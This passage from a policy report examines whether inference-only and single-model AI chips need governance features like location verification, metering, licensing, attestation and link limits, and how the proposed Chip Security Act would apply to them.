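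In practice, it depends on whether the declaration is true and stays true. IFP argued in *The H20 Problem* that the cluster DeepSeek used for its V3 model, like Tencent's H20s, probably broke the supercomputer control. IFP was reasoning from outside and did not prove either case. Declarations are hard to check partly because an outsider cannot see the size of a private cluster or the programs running on it.

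Use-based rules also restrict honest companies by accident. A retailer whose recommender system includes a language model might not know whether the exemption still applies, and might give up the chips to be safe. A dishonest company could describe a chatbot as a shopping recommender to claim the exemption.

Under a rule based on use, a designer would mainly respond by changing the marketing, since the circuits could stay the same. A maker could sell a programmable chip as a recommendation processor, as long as the buyer was willing to call it one too. For the rule to work, an inspector would need access to the data centre, or the chip would need a way to show what it had been running.

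## Do inference-only and fixed-function chips need governance features?

Programmable inference chips need nearly all the governance features that GPUs do, because their owners can put them to the same uses. A single-model chip needs fewer, because nobody can train a large model on it and checks against training are therefore unnecessary. However, people can still smuggle the chip, and its maker can't replace the model after the sale.

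Whether these chips need a given governance feature depends on the harm it addresses. Proposals most often mention location verification, usage metering and remote licensing. Two others are also relevant: attestation, which gives outsiders signed evidence of what a chip is running, and limits on linking chips into large clusters.

### Location verification

To check where a chip is, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay gives an upper limit on the distance:

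maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China. An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. The method fails if someone copies the chip's cryptographic key, so the chip has to store it securely.

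Location verification addresses diversion, in which a chip reaches a forbidden buyer or country. Smugglers can divert any chip that such a buyer wants, whatever it computes, but the unit worth checking depends on the chip. One Groq 3 holds only half a gigabyte and is useless alone, so locating the rack would be nearly as good as locating each of its 256 chips. Taalas's HC1 holds a whole model, so checking only the server would miss a card that someone had moved to another machine. Losing an HC1 matters little because anyone can download its model, but losing a card with a near-frontier model would matter much more.

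### Usage metering

A meter counts a chip's operations so that an owner cannot hide a large training run. One of the three designs Ansari describes spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip works. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would occupy less than 1% of an H100. Another design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This design is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

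The cheapest design adapts the performance counters already in chips like the H100. Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile owner, because engineers built the counters for debugging. He cites an estimate that metering would take 18 months to four years to develop fully, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have it.

Counting operations is a poor way to monitor inference. When an H20 runs decode for one user, an operation count would make the chip look nearly idle even while its memory was working at full speed. The H100's counters also record memory accesses and traffic between chips, which would be a better measure of decode.

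A meter can also raise false alarms. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand H20s running at 40% of their 8-bit peak would pass that threshold in about 14 weeks, even if they ran only inference for customers. The count would need evidence of what the operations were for.

On a single-model chip, counting tokens would be enough to meter computation, because each token takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic. But there is no training run to detect, so a government would need the meter only if it wanted to limit how heavily people used the model.

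### Remote licensing

A licensed chip runs for a fixed time or number of operations, then slows down or stops until it receives a new signed authorisation. In the offline version, the operator loads the authorisation by hand, so the chip needs no network connection. Licensing is meant to stop someone from using a chip after diverting it or breaking an agreement.

That harm can arise with all three kinds of chip. Licensing has an extra use on a single-model chip, because it may be the only remote way to withdraw the model.

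It also gives the licensor power over customers. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) distinguish rulesets, which impose the same predictable restrictions on every chip, from discretionary enforcement, which lets some party restrict particular users' chips or shut them down. A foreign hospital or bank would have good reason to avoid chips subject to discretionary enforcement.

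### Attestation of what is running

In attestation, a secure processor calculates a short fingerprint of the software and weights on the chip and signs it. An inspector compares the fingerprint with an approved list, without needing to see the weights. This addresses the risk that a chip is used for a forbidden task or model. Any programmable inference chip carries that risk, and so does a transformer-only chip, because its owner can load any transformer that fits.

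A regulator could instead infer the task from signals such as power draw, network traffic and memory bandwidth. Ansari reports that classifiers using such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested them against owners who try to disguise the work. Another proposed signal is the share of multiply-accumulates among all instructions, which helps to tell AI from other computing. It would be of little use on a transformer-only chip, where AI is the only possible workload.

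Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because the chips that generate attempts run the same software as a commercial chatbot, so a classifier looking for training would probably not flag them. A signed record of how often the weights change could help, since a chatbot may keep the same weights for weeks while a reinforcement-learning cluster keeps receiving new ones. The record would not reveal an owner who was using the chips to generate synthetic data, because the weights stay the same.

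A single-model chip needs much less. Its maker can certify the model once, and an inspector can run test prompts on a sample and compare the results with those from the same compressed model on a GPU. But adapters change how the model behaves, so the chip would need to attest to any it loads.

### Limits on linking chips

BIS's 2023 example of an exempt product shows how such a limit could work. It allowed fast links within a group of up to 256 chips, but limited links to anything outside the group to one gigabyte per second in at least one direction.

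The limit would slow training a great deal. If two groups trained copies of a model with 70 billion weights, they would need to exchange 140 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients at each step. At one gigabyte per second, each exchange would take more than two minutes. Methods that exchange updates less often would reduce the delay.

Inference would hardly slow down. A group of 256 H20s has about 25 terabytes of memory, enough to run any model in this report without splitting it across groups. A group of Groq 3 chips holds only 128 gigabytes, so larger models would have to span several groups, but only the activations would pass between them. For Llama 3 70B, that is about 16 kilobytes per token, so a link of one gigabyte per second could carry about 60,000 tokens per second.

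Reinforcement learning would also continue under a link limit, because sending the largest model's new weights to Yan and colleagues' H20s would take about 170 seconds, compared with 113 over the link they used. A link limit is therefore useful against pretraining on programmable inference chips, but not against large deployments or generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

| Feature | Harm it addresses | Programmable inference chip | Transformer-only chip | Single-model chip |
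|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Diversion | Arises | Arises | Arises, but matters only if the model is worth controlling |
| Usage metering | Hidden training runs | Arises | Arises if it has backward circuits | Does not arise |
| Remote licensing | Use after diversion or a broken agreement | Arises | Arises | Arises, and the model is hard to withdraw otherwise |
| Attestation | Forbidden models or tasks | Arises | Arises for any transformer that fits | Arises only through adapters |
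| Link limits | Large training clusters | Arises | Arises if it has backward circuits | Does not arise |

### The case for including these chips

Programmable inference chips can help develop models as well as run them, so exempting them from governance features would leave part of a frontier laboratory's hardware unchecked. The exempt chips could also be used to run stolen models. If governance features protected a model's weights on ordinary chips, a thief would look for fast chips without those features.

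Hidden inference chips are also hard to find from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 32 or so H20s that a thousand agents need for decode would fit in four servers. The paper also reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has identified the facilities for only 15% of them. Registering a chip when the maker sells it is therefore easier than searching for it later.

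An exemption would also change what companies build. Nvidia designed the H20 around the export thresholds within weeks. If the definition of "inference chip" were vague, a company could meet it by changing only its marketing. Google's TPU 8i, which can also train models, would be an obvious candidate for the exemption.

Features would do less against small violations, though. Aarne and Petrie propose thorough tests on a random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand. The chance of catching at least one compromised device is:

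chance of detection = 1 − (1 − sampling rate)ⁿ

Here n is the number of compromised devices. The chance is 63% with 1,000 devices, enough for a serious training effort, and 3% with 32. Aarne and Petrie accept that a few compromised chips could be enough to break deployment rules, and that one could be enough to extract a powerful model. The case for governance features on inference chips is strongest where the danger comes from large numbers of chips.

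### The case for leaving them out

Small vendors would bear the highest cost per chip because much of the expense is fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends $20 million to design, test and certify a secure processor. That is about 0.02% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue, 2% of the roughly $1 billion in contracts that Etched has reported, and 20% of revenue for a start-up with $100 million in sales. The ratios between the companies would be the same for any amount.

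Shared designs could lower the cost of governance features. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source projects for the secure processors these features need, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments and philanthropists could fund such work. They also explain that a regulator can't simply tell start-ups to copy Nvidia, because a manufacturer's security functions may be too closely tied to the rest of its hardware.

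Some chips may lack the components that governance features depend on. Taalas left fast links out of the HC1, and a designer with the same priorities might leave out a secure processor or updatable firmware. Koopmanschap and Barten say that equipment outside the chip, such as power and network monitors, might verify chips without built-in security, but they leave open whether this works in every case. External verification should be easier than usual for a single-model chip, because the chip can do so few things.

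A badly made governance feature can also be worse than none. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could use a mandated mechanism to find or disable chips in American government and military systems. It criticised an earlier Senate bill, but the concern applies to any remote function. Aarne and Petrie say competition already leads commercial chip makers to skimp on security testing. A start-up with one product and few security engineers would probably find it harder than Nvidia to do this testing well.

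A chip that can't train needs no check against training, so single-model chips don't need metering or link limits. It is still necessary to know where a chip is if it contains a powerful model. The argument also doesn't apply to chips that can train, even slowly.

### Is fixed function itself a safeguard?

A chip that can do only one thing is harder to misuse, which might seem to make governance features unnecessary. Aarne and Petrie suggest a related idea in a footnote: encouraging makers to limit what most consumer AI chips can do, much as game consoles make it difficult to run arbitrary software. The incentive could be a small tax on "generality" or on fast networking. If most buyers needed only a narrow range of functions, they would lose little, while anyone stockpiling the chips would find them less useful.

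Aarne and Petrie propose restricting chips that would otherwise have no controls, but not as a substitute for governance features in data centres. A game console's restrictions also depend partly on software, which an owner may be able to change. Hardwired weights are a more durable restriction, since no update can make the HC1 run another large model.

The restriction helps only if the permitted model is safe. A hardwired model that can find software vulnerabilities will keep that ability for as long as the chip works. The weights also come with the chip, so the buyer can use them without having to steal them.

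An operator who learns of a dangerous flaw in a model can load a corrected version onto a programmable chip the same day, but a single-model chip has to be replaced. Taalas needs about two months to prepare a new version, and then someone has to make the chips and swap out the old ones in every data centre. If the maker has gone out of business, there may be no replacement.

This matters most when the owner is honest. An honest owner can't fix the problem properly if the model is wired into the chip, and has to work around it, for instance by filtering prompts and answers on the server that feeds the chip. A hostile owner could refuse the correction even on a programmable chip, so the regulator loses little in that case if the model is wired in.

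Adapters offer a partial remedy, since the owner of an HC1 could load one that corrected some of the model's behaviour. But someone else could use an adapter to weaken the model's refusals. A maker could design the chip to accept only signed adapters, but this would require the kind of secure processor that a fixed-function design was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Thresholds in the technical literature

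Writers on hardware governance generally set a performance threshold and treat all AI accelerators above it alike. Koopmanschap and Barten say their analysis does not depend on the type of accelerator, though it excludes consumer GPUs and ordinary processors.

In a comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven include a registry of chip locations, five include limits on bandwidth or delay between chips, four include kill switches and three include offline licensing. The registry, the most common measure, suits every kind of inference chip. The limits on bandwidth or delay would not affect a single-model chip that works alone.

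Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden facilities becomes impractical first, while monitoring known chips and tracking new ones remain possible. Inference needs far fewer chips than training, so their argument supports tracking inference chips from the factory.

Aarne and Petrie argue that thresholds are always imperfect but still workable, using 3A090 as their example. They say its October 2023 revision appears to have covered the relevant chips, so that smuggling replaced legal circumvention. But the revision left out the H20, which Chinese companies then bought in large numbers without needing a licence.

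Aarne and Petrie's more useful suggestion is a low threshold for registration. A registry costs little to run, and governments could extend other duties to the registered chips later if they proved more dangerous than expected. Aarne and Petrie would let countries renegotiate the thresholds as technology changes. They also allow requirements based on the buyer or the intended use, though an operator can change the use of a programmable chip after delivery.

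Ansari argues against waiting for perfect features because the right standard is tamper evidence, meaning that inspectors can tell when someone has interfered with a chip. The features that treaties most need are the least mature, and chip manufacturing may become less concentrated before those features are ready. A rule for inference chips that started with registration and location would not depend on them.

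### How the Chip Security Act would reach inference chips

The Chip Security Act is the main American proposal to tie a governance feature to the export definition. The original bill, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered product. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

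On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip bills in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The House's final version includes the Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The Act was not yet law on December 8, when Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week.

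Huizenga (2026), the bill's sponsor, set out a detailed version of it on June 28 in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Congress may have changed the text since. This version covers products in 3A090 and related entries, including 4A090, the entry for computers that contain such chips. It does not mention inference or training, and it has no exemption for fixed-function chips or small vendors. It excludes central processors, network switches, and chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

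The Act would therefore cover nearly all purpose-built inference chips, from Meta's MTIA v2 to the Groq 3, when they are exported or transferred abroad, but not chips in the United States. Whether it covered the HC1 would depend on that chip's TPP, which is uncertain. Read literally, the Act would also cover separately sold HBM, which is in paragraph .c of 3A090 and cannot respond to a ping.

The H20 is below the 3A090 thresholds, but the June text also covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". Commerce could argue that the H20 is substantially similar to the H100 because it uses the same die and can match it in decode. Nvidia could reply that the H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance, and that such a broad reading would make the thresholds pointless. The text does not specify which function counts. If Congress wants to cover high-bandwidth inference chips,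 naming a measure of bandwidth would be safer.

The required feature is more flexible than the coverage. Commerce could accept any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company or another reliable one, if the chips stay under secure American control;
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server;
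- other methods that show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

This attestation covers where the chips are but not what they run. It suits Google and Microsoft, which operate their own chips in foreign data centres. A start-up that sells racks to a foreign customer loses control of them and would probably need audits or location checks. The flexibility could therefore favour large companies.

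It does answer the objection about chips without secure processors. An auditor can count HC1 cards whether or not they have suitable firmware, and the June text does not direct Commerce to require location features that need hardware changes. But Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random. With notice, an owner could move chips before the auditor arrived, or bring them back for the audit. Small, self-contained inference cards would be especially easy to move.

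The Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing. Even if Foster's account is right, it shows only that the largest chip company could comply.

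Supporters sometimes overstate the Act's protections. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. The June text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function. This does not ban such mechanisms, and the text leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact.

The Act would first address chip diversion, but its requirements could expand. Commerce would have up to a year to issue the final rule. Within two years of enactment, it would also have to assess stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and it could later make them compulsory. Workload metering or attestation might become legal requirements this way, and single-model chips would then face checks designed for training unless Commerce exempted them.

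### Exemption, lighter duties or equal treatment

A full exemption would save the most money and be the easiest to abuse. An exemption based on how chips are marketed would cover the TPU 8i and many other programmable chips. Limiting it to chips whose main weights are physically fixed would make it much harder to exploit, and very few chips would qualify today. However, that would still exempt a chip with a powerful model built in from any location check.

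Equal treatment leaves designers no boundary to exploit. It is the right policy for programmable inference chips, including SRAM-only ones, because their uses overlap with those of GPUs and their owners can change the software at any time. It is also right for transformer-only chips until a maker proves that its design has no circuits for the backward pass. That proof would make only the checks on training unnecessary, because the chip could still generate the attempts that reinforcement learning uses to train a model.

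Holding single-model chips to the same rules as other AI chips would waste money on metering and link limits. Under a lighter set of duties, the maker would register each sale, certify the model, and either provide a location check or accept audits. Registration alone would be enough for a small model that anyone could download. For a model close to the frontier, the maker might also have to offer a way to withdraw it, such as an expiring licence, because a software update could not remove a model built into the chip.

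The lighter duties would need a strict eligibility test, because a maker could hardwire a model but add enough room for adapters that the owner could turn it into a substantially different one. The rule would have to cap the share of weights that an owner can change, and inspectors would have to check sample chips against the engineering documents.

The June text would let Commerce vary the required mechanism by region and by party, but it does not mention chip type. Commerce could probably still treat chip types differently through its general discretion over which techniques are feasible and appropriate. Because it could vary the mechanism by party, it could also let a start-up begin with audits and add a location check once its sales could support the cost.
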